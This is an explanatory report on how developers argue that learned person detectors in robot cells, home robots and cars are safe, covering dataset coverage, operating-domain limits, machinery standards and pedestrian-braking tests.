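# Dataset coverage and operating-domain arguments for the safety of learned person detectors

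## What a learned person detector does and what a coverage argument claims

A person detector takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and reports whether a person is present and, in most designs, where. A learned detector tells people from everything else using a rule that a training program derived from many labelled example images, rather than one that a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars use such detectors to find pedestrians, and factory engineers would like to use them beside robots, where missing a person can result in a crushed hand or a death.

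Before a detector takes on that job, someone has to show that it is safe enough. One way is a coverage argument. The developers write down the conditions under which the detector is meant to work, called its operating domain or operational design domain (ODD). They then show that their training and test images span those conditions, including the bodies, postures, clothing, lighting and obstructions that occur there. There is no settled answer to how much coverage is enough, or to the harder question of whether any amount of coverage can replace evidence about how often the detector misses people.

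### The robot cell

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a case at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. The laboratory there imitates a production hall with a robot arm in the middle. Trained workers walk around it freely, sometimes carrying things such as tool boxes, and automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move goods) share the floor. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images of the arm from different angles, so that a person hidden from one camera may still be visible to another.

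The arm must stop when the detector reports a person, but it should keep moving when the detector reports a vehicle, because the designers do not count a collision between arm and vehicle as a safety hazard and assume that the vehicles have their own means of stopping for people. The need to tell people from vehicles is much of the reason for using a learned detector, since a light barrier trips for whatever crosses it. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a project page on the same use case, describes a finer response with three zones. The arm runs at full speed in the first, slows for a person in the second and stops for a person in the third.

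Both descriptions include conventional motion detection as a fallback for people the learned detector fails to recognise. Motion detection can detect a moving worker in an unfamiliar suit, but not a person lying still.

### Learning, testing and two kinds of error

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the learning task in its usual form. The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, such as boxes drawn around the people in it. An unknown function f maps images to correct labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its error on the pairs is small, with the aim of finding a function h that approximates f. A single high-definition colour frame contains over six million numbers, so the pairs sample only a minute part of the possible inputs, and the detector's safety depends on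 how h behaves on the rest.

Developers therefore hold back some images for testing. Paterson and colleagues ask for three sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for judging candidate models, and verification data that stay independent of the development team until a model is ready for release. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to a simulated emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. Of the simulator's eight human figures, three are in the development set, two in the internal test set and three in the verification set. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification set, which makes the test demanding but also means that the model was not trained on any child figures.

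A detector can err by missing a person (a false negative) or by reporting a person who is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). Most detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and lowering the threshold on that score reduces misses but increases false alarms. How worthwhile this is depends on the machine. In the robot cell, a false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily and reduces production, but on a road it can injure someone. Borg and colleagues rated needless braking as potentially fatal, with almost no chance for the driver to counteract it.

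A miss rate should also specify whether it counts frames or encounters. An encounter lasts from the moment a person enters the monitored area until they leave, and usually spans many frames. At ten frames a second, someone who spends four seconds near the arm appears in 40. Suppose two detectors each miss people in 20 per cent of frames. The first misses everybody in every fifth frame, so the arm still stops for everybody, with a slight delay. The second misses one person in five for their whole encounter, so the arm never stops for those people.

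In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) set a limit on how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. Their car's camera takes 30 frames a second, and the detector may miss a given pedestrian in at most one frame in five. The requirement tolerates these misses because the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame. They could not test whether their own detector met the requirement.

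### What machine safety asks for

Machinery engineers start from the safety function, the action that prevents harm, which here is stopping the arm when a person is near. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the level a machine needs depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. The ranges below come from IFA's guide. The last column converts the upper limit of each range into the average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs day and night.

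| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |

Kurzidem and colleagues chose level b for the robot cell, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The detector missed about a quarter of the labelled people in a deliberately difficult test set. This miss rate can't be compared directly with the limit, because it is measured over people in frames rather than per hour. To convert it to failures per hour, an engineer must know how often people approach the arm and how misses cluster within an encounter.

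The hourly figure is also a poor match for a detector's misses, because it describes hardware that breaks at random. Engineers calculate it from the reliability of components, the structure of the circuit and the quality of its self-tests. IFA separates random failures from systematic faults, which are present from the design onwards and which standards address mainly through rules for careful development. A detector that misses crouching people because it learned from upright ones has a systematic fault. Nothing in it has broken, and it will miss the next crouching person for the same reason. Kurzidem and colleagues apply the hourly limit to misses anyway. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, noted in 2025 that no established rules yet settle how AI fits into functional safety.

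### Why the data stand in for a specification

A learned detector lacks the simple specification and test that a light curtain has. The curtain is a row of parallel light beams, and the machine stops when something interrupts one. The manufacturer states a detection capability, which is the size of the smallest object the curtain will reliably detect, and a technician can check it by passing a test rod of that size through the beams. The rod is a fair substitute for a finger or an arm because the curtain responds only to whether an opaque object blocks light, as skin, gloves and fire-resistant fabric all do.

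Camera-based detectors have no test rod that stands in for a person. Kurzidem and colleagues ask "What defines a human?" and point out that machine learning is most useful exactly where a formal specification is impossible. Their answer is that the training data represent the specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), gives an example requirement that the component shall identify a person irrespective of their pose. This is easy to understand, but no tester can work through every pose. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements they can state. Developers like this looseness because they don't have to define a person, but it becomes a serious problem for rare events, where a safety engineer needs something concrete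 to test against.

If the data are a learned detector's specification, anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification, which is why coverage matters so much.

### The argument in four steps

Reduced to its skeleton, the coverage argument runs as follows.

1. The written operating domain correctly describes the conditions of use.
2. The training and test data span that domain.
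3. The detector performs well on the test data.
4. Therefore the detector performs well in use.

The description of the operating domain can omit relevant conditions. In DGUV's example, a camera-based detector in an unlit room will report with high confidence that nobody is there. If the written domain doesn't mention lighting failure, nobody collects dark images or notices the gap in the later steps. DGUV suggests adding an ordinary brightness sensor outside the learned component. Kurzidem and colleagues expect to extend their description as testing reveals conditions they had thought irrelevant or had not known about. Paterson and colleagues say that completely describing a complex, open environment is particularly challenging.

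Even when the operating domain is described correctly, the data may not cover it. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote data requirements for a detector at British pedestrian crossings, then checked whether JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, met them. They found no fog, nobody running, no umbrellas and no people with disabilities. Most pedestrians were far closer to the car than the 50 metres at which it must decide whether to stop.

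Their requirements also include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, surroundings and levels of occlusion, but they don't define "sufficient". Borg and colleagues deliberately removed the word and instead required all types of pedestrian in the domain. They could check this because their simulator had a catalogue of eight pedestrian figures, whereas no such catalogue exists of the people who might walk into a factory.

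Good performance on the test data is the easiest step to measure, but an average can still mislead. Gauerhof and colleagues report a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false alarms. It was 29 per cent for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in the image. For unobstructed pedestrians, it was 8 per cent for those between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians who appear small are mostly distant, so the car still has room to brake comfortably for them.

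The conclusion would not follow with certainty even if all three premises were true, because it generalises from a sample. Suppose ten independent images of crouching workers are enough for the attribute "crouching" to count as covered, and the detector finds the worker in all ten. A detector that misses one crouching worker in ten would pass the same test about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

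The way images are collected can also give them an incidental feature in common. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of a dataset in which all the good examples were taken in bright daylight and all the bad ones at night. A model may then learn brightness instead of what actually distinguishes the good examples from the bad, and testing on images from the same collection will not reveal the error.

### Four properties of a dataset

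Much of the literature judges data by four properties that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, proposed.

Data are relevant if they match the intended use. A dataset of German road signs is not relevant to a car intended for British roads. For the robot cell, relevance depends mainly on viewpoint. The cameras are mounted on the ceiling and point down, so a street photograph taken at eye level shows people from the wrong angle.

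A dataset is complete when its data are spread suitably across the operating domain, including the combinations of features that occur there. Paterson and colleagues require their example dataset, for a road-sign detector, to contain every viable combination of six features such as rain, fog and glare. Each feature has three or four values, which gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

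Balance concerns the proportions within the dataset, such as whether each class has a similar number of samples. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6 per cent male. Ashmore and colleagues call balance an internal view of the data, while completeness takes an external view by comparing the data with the world.

Accurate data have sound measurements and labels. Gauerhof and colleagues require every bounding box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. Without the size limit, a labeller could meet the requirement by drawing boxes much larger than the pedestrian.

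Completeness has proved the hardest of the four. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed understanding completeness across an operating domain as an open challenge, and six years later Paterson and colleagues still called it challenging in open environments.

### Completeness and representativeness

The word "complete" is used for two properties of a dataset that are better treated separately. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them for aviation as completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they contain every combination of conditions in the domain. They are representative if conditions appear in the proportions that the domain prescribes, ideally those of real use.

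An invented example for the robot cell shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that 90 per cent of encounters involve an upright worker in ordinary clothes, and the detector misses 1 per cent of these. Another 9 per cent involve a crouching worker, and the detector misses 10 per cent of these. The remaining 1 per cent involve a worker in a full protective suit, and the detector misses 50 per cent of these.

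| Kind of encounter | Share in use | Share in dataset A | Share in dataset B | Miss rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothes | 90% | 91% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Crouching | 9% | 9% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Protective suit | 1% | 0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | 2.3% | 1.8% | 20.3% | |

An engineer might get Dataset A by recording 100 encounters as they happen. A random sample of that size contains no suited worker about 37 per cent of the time. Testing on Dataset A gives an overall miss rate close to the true one, but doesn't show that the detector misses suited workers half the time. Dataset B contains every group in equal numbers, so testing on it reveals this weakness but overstates the overall miss rate almost ninefold.

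Stefani and colleagues measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the share of each condition in the target distribution and Q its share in the data. D is zero when the two distributions match. To keep D finite, they assign a share of one in a million to any condition absent from the data. With the invented figures, D is about 0.08 for dataset A and 0.74 for dataset B. On the researchers' own scale, A rates as "good" even though it contains no suited workers, and B rates as a "fail". A group that is rare in use hardly affects D, however badly the detector performs on it. Their procedure also checks separately for completeness, and A would fail that check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to demonstrate both properties but sets no numerical threshold for representativeness.

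The two properties also conflict when someone repairs a dataset, since each added image of a suited worker makes the data more complete but less like an ordinary day in the hall. Paterson and colleagues accept this for verification data. They think such data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases and need not be balanced or complete. The overall miss rate on such a set therefore does not estimate the miss rate in use. An engineer can still estimate that rate by weighting each group's miss rate by its share of real encounters (for example, 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.3%), provided that each group has enough test cases and someone has counted how often each group approaches the arm.

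## Setting the limits of use in factories and homes

An engineer can weight a group's miss rate only if the group is on a list drawn from the written operating domain. Machine designers already write something similar when they determine a machine's limits. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, puts this step before hazard identification and groups the limits under use, space, time and "other".

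### What an entry contains

Kurzidem and colleagues found nothing specific to machine learning in the machinery standards, so they took the structure of their domain from PAS 1883, a British specification for describing where automated vehicles may drive. That structure has three parts. The environment includes airborne particles, light levels and temperature. The scenery is the production hall, including its background, fixed structures and anything that could hide a person or cast a shadow. The dynamic elements are people, vehicles and the things people carry. They left out noise and mechanical loads, and assumed that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference.

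Every entry has the same five fields, so developers can trace images and tests back to it. The published example is about how fast people move.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; limbs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumptions | The limits apply to all personnel subject to the safety function |

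The form uses "attribute" for the broadest heading, but the attribute that matters for counting coverage is speed of movement, which is in the category row.

The speed limits determine how far a person is assumed to move before the machine stops. If the arm stops one second after someone enters the monitored area, a person walking at the limit of 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the area must extend at least that far beyond the arm's reach. Someone running at 4 metres per second crosses that margin in 0.4 seconds and reaches the arm while it is still moving. An error in the operating domain can therefore lead to an injury even if the detector finds the person in every frame.

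The assumptions field in this example specifies whom the limits apply to, but gives no reason to believe that nobody will run. Kurzidem and colleagues sensibly recommend collecting assumptions in the operating domain, but someone still has to support each one. A site rule might support the assumption that nobody will run, as might a staggered barrier at the entrance that forces people to slow down.

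For human bodies and speeds, the researchers used ISO 7250-1, on basic body measurements, and ISO/TS 15066, on robots that work beside people. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has since absorbed ISO/TS 15066. For the surroundings, they used two standards on climatic and other environmental conditions. Such standards help an engineer remember what to list, but they don't specify which people will be present. The engineer must still decide whose bodies to measure with the methods in ISO 7250-1.

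Machinery engineers use the same walking and limb speeds under ISO 13855 to decide how far a safeguard must stand from a hazard. ISO is still developing a standard on defining and measuring normal walking speed, which its August 2026 update listed among newly registered committee drafts, an early stage (ISO, 2026).

### Enforced, checked or hoped for

People may not keep to a written limit. Some limits can be enforced, for instance with a locked door or with lamps that staff cannot switch off. The machine can check others and stop when they are not met, as with the brightness sensor that DGUV suggested. The developers have to rely on users to keep to the rest.

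Checks that conditions are within the operating domain work better for surroundings than for people. A brightness sensor gives a reading whether or not anyone is in the room, but to check whether a person is running, crouching or wearing an unfamiliar suit, the machine must first detect the person. If the detector misses someone because of their suit, it also fails to register that the suit is outside the domain. A check on people is therefore of little use unless it relies on something other than the detector, such as a turnstile, a badge reader or a pressure-sensitive mat.

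Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes several additional checks, including body-part detection, depth analysis and methods that flag unfamiliar objects. It also describes an "ODD Assist Agent", which uses a large language model to help assess whether operating conditions are safe. These tools could check some limits that would otherwise only be assumed to hold, but a learned checker has its own conditions of use. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) does not use neural networks in its method of recognising unfamiliar conditions, because such a network would need separate training and assurance, and its own operating domain.

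A rough sorting for a typical robot cell and a typical household might look like this.

| Condition | Factory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Light level | Enforced by fixed lamps, checked by a sensor | Checked by a sensor |
| Who is present | Enforced at the door, with gaps | Hoped for |
| Clothing | Enforced by dress rules, with gaps | Hoped for |
| Walking speed | Partly enforced by rules and layout | Hoped for |
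| Posture | Hoped for | Hoped for |
| Layout and furniture | Enforced by a procedure for changes | Partly checked against a stored map |
| Mirrors and glass | Enforced by removing or covering them | Checked at installation, then hoped for |

### The factory

A factory engineer has the considerable advantage of being able to plan for working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, does not apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access. Kurzidem and colleagues also assume that the workers are trained and that all mandatory workplace safety rules apply.

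An employer can further narrow the conditions the detector must handle. Requiring everyone to wear one of three models of high-visibility vest replaces a wide variety of outer garments with three that the developers can photograph. Badge readers keep unauthorized people away from the arm, and floor markings keep pallets from blocking the cameras.

These rules suit the regular staff, but access control also admits other people who are authorised to be in the hall. Visitors come in a group, wearing borrowed vests over office clothes, and hide one another from the cameras. A contractor arrives in another employer's protective clothing and climbs a ladder, which brings their head much closer to a ceiling camera than any head in the training images. A cleaner comes after the shift, perhaps with half the lamps off, and bends over a trolley that hides their legs.

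Training staff doesn't solve this either, since it changes how people behave more than how they look. Staff trained not to run will still crouch to pick up a screw. One of the difficult images that Kurzidem and colleagues staged shows a person bending to tie a shoe.

Often the best remedy for a gap in the dataset is to set an enforceable limit on use instead of collecting more data. If a robot arm is locked off with a padlock that a supervisor can inspect whenever contractors or cleaners are in its work area, the developers don't need images of people on ladders.

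A person lying injured is different, because no rule applies to someone who has fainted or has just been struck by the arm. An emergency can also break several limits at once when the lighting fails, smoke fills the hall, the doors unlock and firefighters come in wearing suits. Kurzidem and colleagues name fire protection suits and people lying on the floor as cases a detector may miss. An alarm that cuts power to the arm would protect the firefighters, but a worker who collapses and lies still triggers neither the alarm nor the motion detection. The domain therefore has to keep people who are lying down, however rare they are.

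A gate that counts people in and out would help catch people the detector misses. If the count shows two people inside and the detector reports one, the robot arm can stop. This check doesn't depend on the undetected person's posture or clothes, but it would fail if two people squeezed through the gate together.

A manufacturer or integrator usually writes these limits, but the employer who runs the site has to keep to them. ISO's standards do not set requirements for users, according to ISHN's *Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard Now Available for Purchase*, so American standard-setters added a third part to their national version of ISO 10218 for companies that use robot cells. If a detector's safety depends on a dress rule, the employer needs to know that the rule protects people from the robot, and that relaxing it for a hot week changes the detector's conditions of use.

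### The home

ISO's (2019) guidance on applying ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, includes a worked example of a robot that fetches and carries for elderly people at home. The robot weighs 150 kilograms, stands about 1.5 metres tall and travels at up to 1 metre per second. It has one arm and a folding tray, works almost entirely on its own once given a command, and belongs to a user with no technical training.

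Such robots usually carry their protective sensors. Fraunhofer's ceiling cameras always view the same hall, but a household robot's sensors view a different background in every room, from a low position and often at close range. Residents also move chairs, leave laundry on the floor and put up Christmas trees. A stored map can help detect that something has changed, but not whether the change affects the detector.

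People also vary more in homes than in factories. A visiting grandchild may crawl towards the robot, with a body size and posture that no dataset of factory workers contains. Adults lie on the floor to exercise or to look under the sofa. They also fall, which is easy to foresee in a home where the robot serves an elderly person, and someone who has fallen may be unable to get out of the robot's way. Homes have no dress code, so a resident may wear a mask and a padded costume at carnival time.

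More training images can help a detector find someone asleep under a blanket with one foot showing. If the person is completely covered and the blanket looks like any other, more images won't help a detector that uses an ordinary camera. Developers then have to use another kind of sensor or make contact harmless, for example by limiting the robot's speed and force.

Mirrors cause different errors. A detector may report a resident's reflection as a second person, which makes the robot slow down unnecessarily. It may also place the resident behind the wall, where the reflection appears to be, and the robot could then keep its distance from the wrong spot.

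Designers of a home robot must decide whether it should stop for pets. A crawling infant and a large dog are similar in height and both move on all fours, so a detector could confuse them. If the robot keeps moving for dogs, that confusion could injure a child. If it stops for both, the confusion no longer matters, although the robot will take longer to finish its tasks in a home with a lively dog. The scope of ISO 13482, as ISO (2014) summarises it, includes domestic animals "where appropriate", so stopping for them may be a safety requirement anyway. The general machinery standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design — Risk assessment and risk reduction* (2010), leaves out risks to animals. The designers of Fraunhofer's robot cell want the arm to keep moving for vehicles, so they cannot make confusion between people and vehicles harmless by stopping for both.

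A home also has no supervisor. In a factory, somebody may notice and report that a new lamp dazzles a camera, but the owner of a household robot may be asleep or may have left a toddler alone in the room. Almost every limit on people's age, clothing, posture and speed therefore depends on an instruction manual.

### What the service-robot standards expect

To reduce a risk under ISO's guidance, designers must first make the machine inherently safer, for instance lighter or slower. If that is impossible or insufficient, they add safeguards. They may rely on information for the user, such as a limit stated in the manual alone, only after those two steps.

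Under the same guidance, the manufacturer identifies foreseeable misuse during the risk assessment and changes the design to make it less likely. Misuse that the manufacturer cannot eliminate helps determine the robot's intended uses and limitations of use. In the fetch-and-carry example, the assessors added limits during the assessment, partly to exclude hazards and partly to make the risks easier to estimate and reduce. They ruled out steps, slopes of 5 degrees or more, and sharp, very hot or burning objects.

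Some of these limits can be enforced more reliably than others. The robot can measure a slope with a tilt sensor and stop if it is too steep, but keeping it from carrying a knife depends on the user not asking it to, or on the robot recognising the knife.

This procedure is in some tension with the scope of ISO 13482, which includes use under reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer might list "keep infants off the floor while the robot is moving" as a limit of use, but can foresee that families will break it. The choice of limits also affects who is to blame for an accident. Under ISO's guidance, the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, and users are not responsible for harm from its autonomous decisions when they use it as intended. A narrower definition of intended use therefore leaves users without this protection in more accidents.

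The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. Its British publication, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), describes robots that serve their intended users "irrespective of age or capability". According to its introduction, more complete numerical data for children, elderly people and pregnant women may have to wait for future editions. Designers therefore have to consider everyone, even though the data for many people are incomplete.

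A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2024 voting draft no longer covers robots that carry passengers, and it leaves floor cleaners and lawn mowers to other standards. It cites ISO 13855, which gives approach speeds for factories, but a footnote says readers should consider whether such figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A designer who copies 1,600 mm/s from Fraunhofer's entry into a household operating domain would have to justify using that speed where a four-year-old might run toward the robot.

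UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. The current edition is dated 2024 and was released in April 2025. According to UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), the standard includes commercial robots that operate without help from an instructed or skilled person, although such a person may set them up. It excludes robots used only for industrial purposes and robots that treat, steady or move people in hospitals, care facilities or homes, so it does not cover some household assistants.

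UL 3300 also defines "vulnerable persons" as people at greater risk because of their age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or "inability to access product safety information", according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025). The last criterion matters for operating domains because an infant or a confused patient cannot follow a limit that appears only in a manual, and a guest will probably never see it. UL Standards & Engagement describes these provisions as first steps that it expects to expand.

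A good result in a performance test does not show that a robot is safe. According to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026), the new edition of EN IEC 62849, a performance standard for household robots, has tougher obstacle-avoidance tests but sets no safety requirements.

### What a narrow domain costs

Narrowing the domain makes coverage easier, because there are fewer kinds of people and situations to collect data on. It can also lower the measured miss rate without making anyone safer. In the invented robot cell described earlier, the detector missed 1 per cent of upright workers, 10 per cent of crouching ones and 50 per cent of those in protective suits. The table below shows what happens when the stated domain excludes some of these groups but the same people still walk up to the arm.

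| Written domain | Groups to cover | Miss rate inside the domain | Miss rate in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| No protective suits | 2 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| No suits and no crouching | 1 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

With the narrowest domain, an engineer could collect images of upright workers only, achieve full coverage and report a miss rate of 1 per cent. In general, the miss rate in the hall is

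m = (1 − q) × m_in + q × m_out,

where q is the share of encounters that fall outside the domain, and m_in and m_out are the miss rates inside and outside it. For the narrowest domain, q is 10 per cent and m_out is 14 per cent, which brings the total back to 2.3 per cent. Tests on data from inside the domain estimate only m_in. They give no information about q or m_out, and q depends on doors, rules and habits rather than on the detector.

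Enforcing the limits of use achieves some of the improvement in practice. If a rule at the door keeps out nine in ten of the suited workers, the miss rate in the hall falls to about 1.9 per cent, but no comparable rule could stop people from crouching.

An exclusion therefore makes sense when someone can easily enforce it, as with locking off the arm during cleaning. Otherwise, the developers have to collect the missing data, add a sensor or make the machine less dangerous. They also need to keep tracking how often people leave the domain, since habits change. Even perfect enforcement would not show that the written conditions match those in which the model works.

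### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts who define an operating domain in advance can forget some conditions and find some relationships between them hard to state. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, separate the parameters and their ranges from the rules about how the parameters constrain one another. An expert can easily write down ranges of light levels and working hours, but may not think of the cleaner who works late in half-light. The researchers propose recording the conditions first and computing the domain from the recordings.

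Their method treats each recorded condition as a point x_i in a space with one axis per parameter, such as altitude or speed. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function α_i(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where recordings lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. A combined score then measures how well the recordings support any condition x:

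α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)).

If two recorded points each give a new condition a score of 0.6, and the others give it 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions, such as 10 per cent. If the data include conditions marked as outside the domain, the program shrinks the most influential bell curves until those conditions' scores are low enough.

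Christensen and colleagues tested this on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the domain. But at the 10 per cent setting it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because large parts of both domains were missing from the recordings. Missing so much of a domain is a cautious error if the machine stops whenever it leaves the computed region, but a dangerous one if developers use that region to decide which images to collect.

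Six months of recordings from a robot cell would probably include the cleaner who works late, but probably not a worker who has collapsed, so the computed domain would leave that worker out. If staff routinely step over a barrier to save time, the recordings would also make this part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a domain computed this way omits valid conditions that nobody recorded and includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings.

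People are also harder to record than aircraft. Light level and walking speed can be plotted on numerical axes, but costumes and blankets have no natural numerical scale. People also have to be found in the recordings before their posture or speed can become a data point. If the detector is used to find them, the domain will leave out the people it misses, who are the ones the developers most need to know about.

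If developers compute the operating domain from their training data, the data will cover it almost by construction, so they learn little from checking coverage. An expert-written domain may be incomplete, but it at least gives them something independent to compare the data with.

Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert-written domains, not replace them. In a factory, safety engineers could list the rare and dangerous cases, such as a person lying injured, even if no one has recorded them. Recordings in which human reviewers or a separate sensor have located the people could then show which ordinary combinations the engineers forgot and how often people leave the written domain. Tests of the detector cannot measure this frequency, q.

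## Checking whether the data show people as they look at work

Once developers have written down who may come near the machine, they can check whether their images show such people. Many start with a detector that someone else trained on public images, mostly street scenes or pictures from the internet. People at work dress and move differently from the people in those images, and a factory camera often films them from above.

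### Street photographs and factory images

In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Five came from cameras on vehicles, one from vehicles and phones, and two from the internet. Snow, fog and smoke do not appear in any of their published descriptions, and rain appears in only three. Indoors, dust and steam matter much more than snow.

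The differences in the people themselves are larger. The table compares a typical street dataset with what a ceiling camera in a factory is likely to record.

| Property | Street dataset | Factory hall |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | From the side, near eye level | From above, often at a steep angle |
| Posture | Walking or standing | Also bending, kneeling, lying and climbing |
| Head | Hair or a hat, face often visible | Helmet, hood or welding mask |
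| Body | Everyday clothes | Overalls, reflective vest, sometimes a full suit |
| Loads | Bags and umbrellas | Boxes, pipes and panels, often held in front of the body |

The viewpoint changes a person's outline. If a camera looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, a standing person of height h appears about h × cos θ tall. At 60 degrees, someone 1.8 metres tall looks 0.9 metres tall, with a large head and short legs. At the same angle, a person lying on the floor with their feet towards the camera appears at about sin θ of their length, or 87 per cent. From a car, a standing person appears at full height, while a person lying down appears as a low shape on the road.

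Carmakers already warn customers about some of these cases. Hsu collected the stated limits of pedestrian warning systems from the owner's manuals of 11 cars from the 2020 model year. Four manuals listed people who are not upright, and four listed people carrying luggage or a large object. Three listed special clothing, oversized clothing or clothing that hides the body's contour. Five gave a minimum height of 0.8 or 1 metre. A worker kneeling in baggy overalls and holding a large box would fall under three of these exclusions.

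Detectors can have trouble even with an upright adult seen from an unfamiliar side. Hsu reports track tests that the American road safety agency NHTSA supervised on the same 11 cars. In daylight, one car warned its driver in all 11 runs in which a mannequin crossed the road, but in only one of five runs in which the mannequin stood in the road or walked away from the car. Another car gave no warning in six crossing runs but warned in all six runs in which the mannequin stood or walked away. The mannequin's movement changed along with its outline, so the tests don't show which of the two affected the warnings.

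### Postures and clothing in the robot cell

Kurzidem and colleagues found the same differences in Fraunhofer's robot cell, where the detector missed about a quarter of the people in a difficult test set. They sorted the dangerous situations into three groups: people partly hidden by objects, people in unusual postures and people with an unexpected appearance.

The researchers attribute the posture failures to public datasets, in which people typically walk or stand upright, and the clothing failures to a lack of variety in clothes and protective gear. To address the clothing failures, they suggest adding images of people in unusual gear and using techniques that adapt a trained model to new conditions. They mention extra training images and programs that locate a person's joints as remedies for the posture failures, but chose motion detection for their own cell.

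The explanation is plausible, but a reader can't tell from a single miss rate for the whole test set whether crouching or a fire suit causes more misses. Bending could also cause misses even with enough training images, because someone who bends down takes up less of the image and may hide their own legs. To show that the training data are at fault, an engineer would have to add images of bending people and check that the detector then finds bending people more often.

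Clothing is easier to isolate, since an experimenter can change a mannequin's outfit and leave everything else alone.

### Three cars and four outfits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran such an experiment on automatic emergency brakes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes the tests of three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar.

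Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- white clothes
- black clothes with a highly reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints

The strips were meant to outline the body's movement, which helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Lamps added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk, and American federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road.

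Three light levels, four outfits and two directions give 24 conditions with low-beam headlights. The researchers also included the black outfit with high beams in each direction, for a total of 26 conditions per car. They planned up to three runs of each condition but stopped early when a car clearly failed or clearly succeeded, for instance when it slowed by less than 3 km/h in two consecutive runs (a failure) or by at least 37 km/h in both (a success). This left 167 runs in all.

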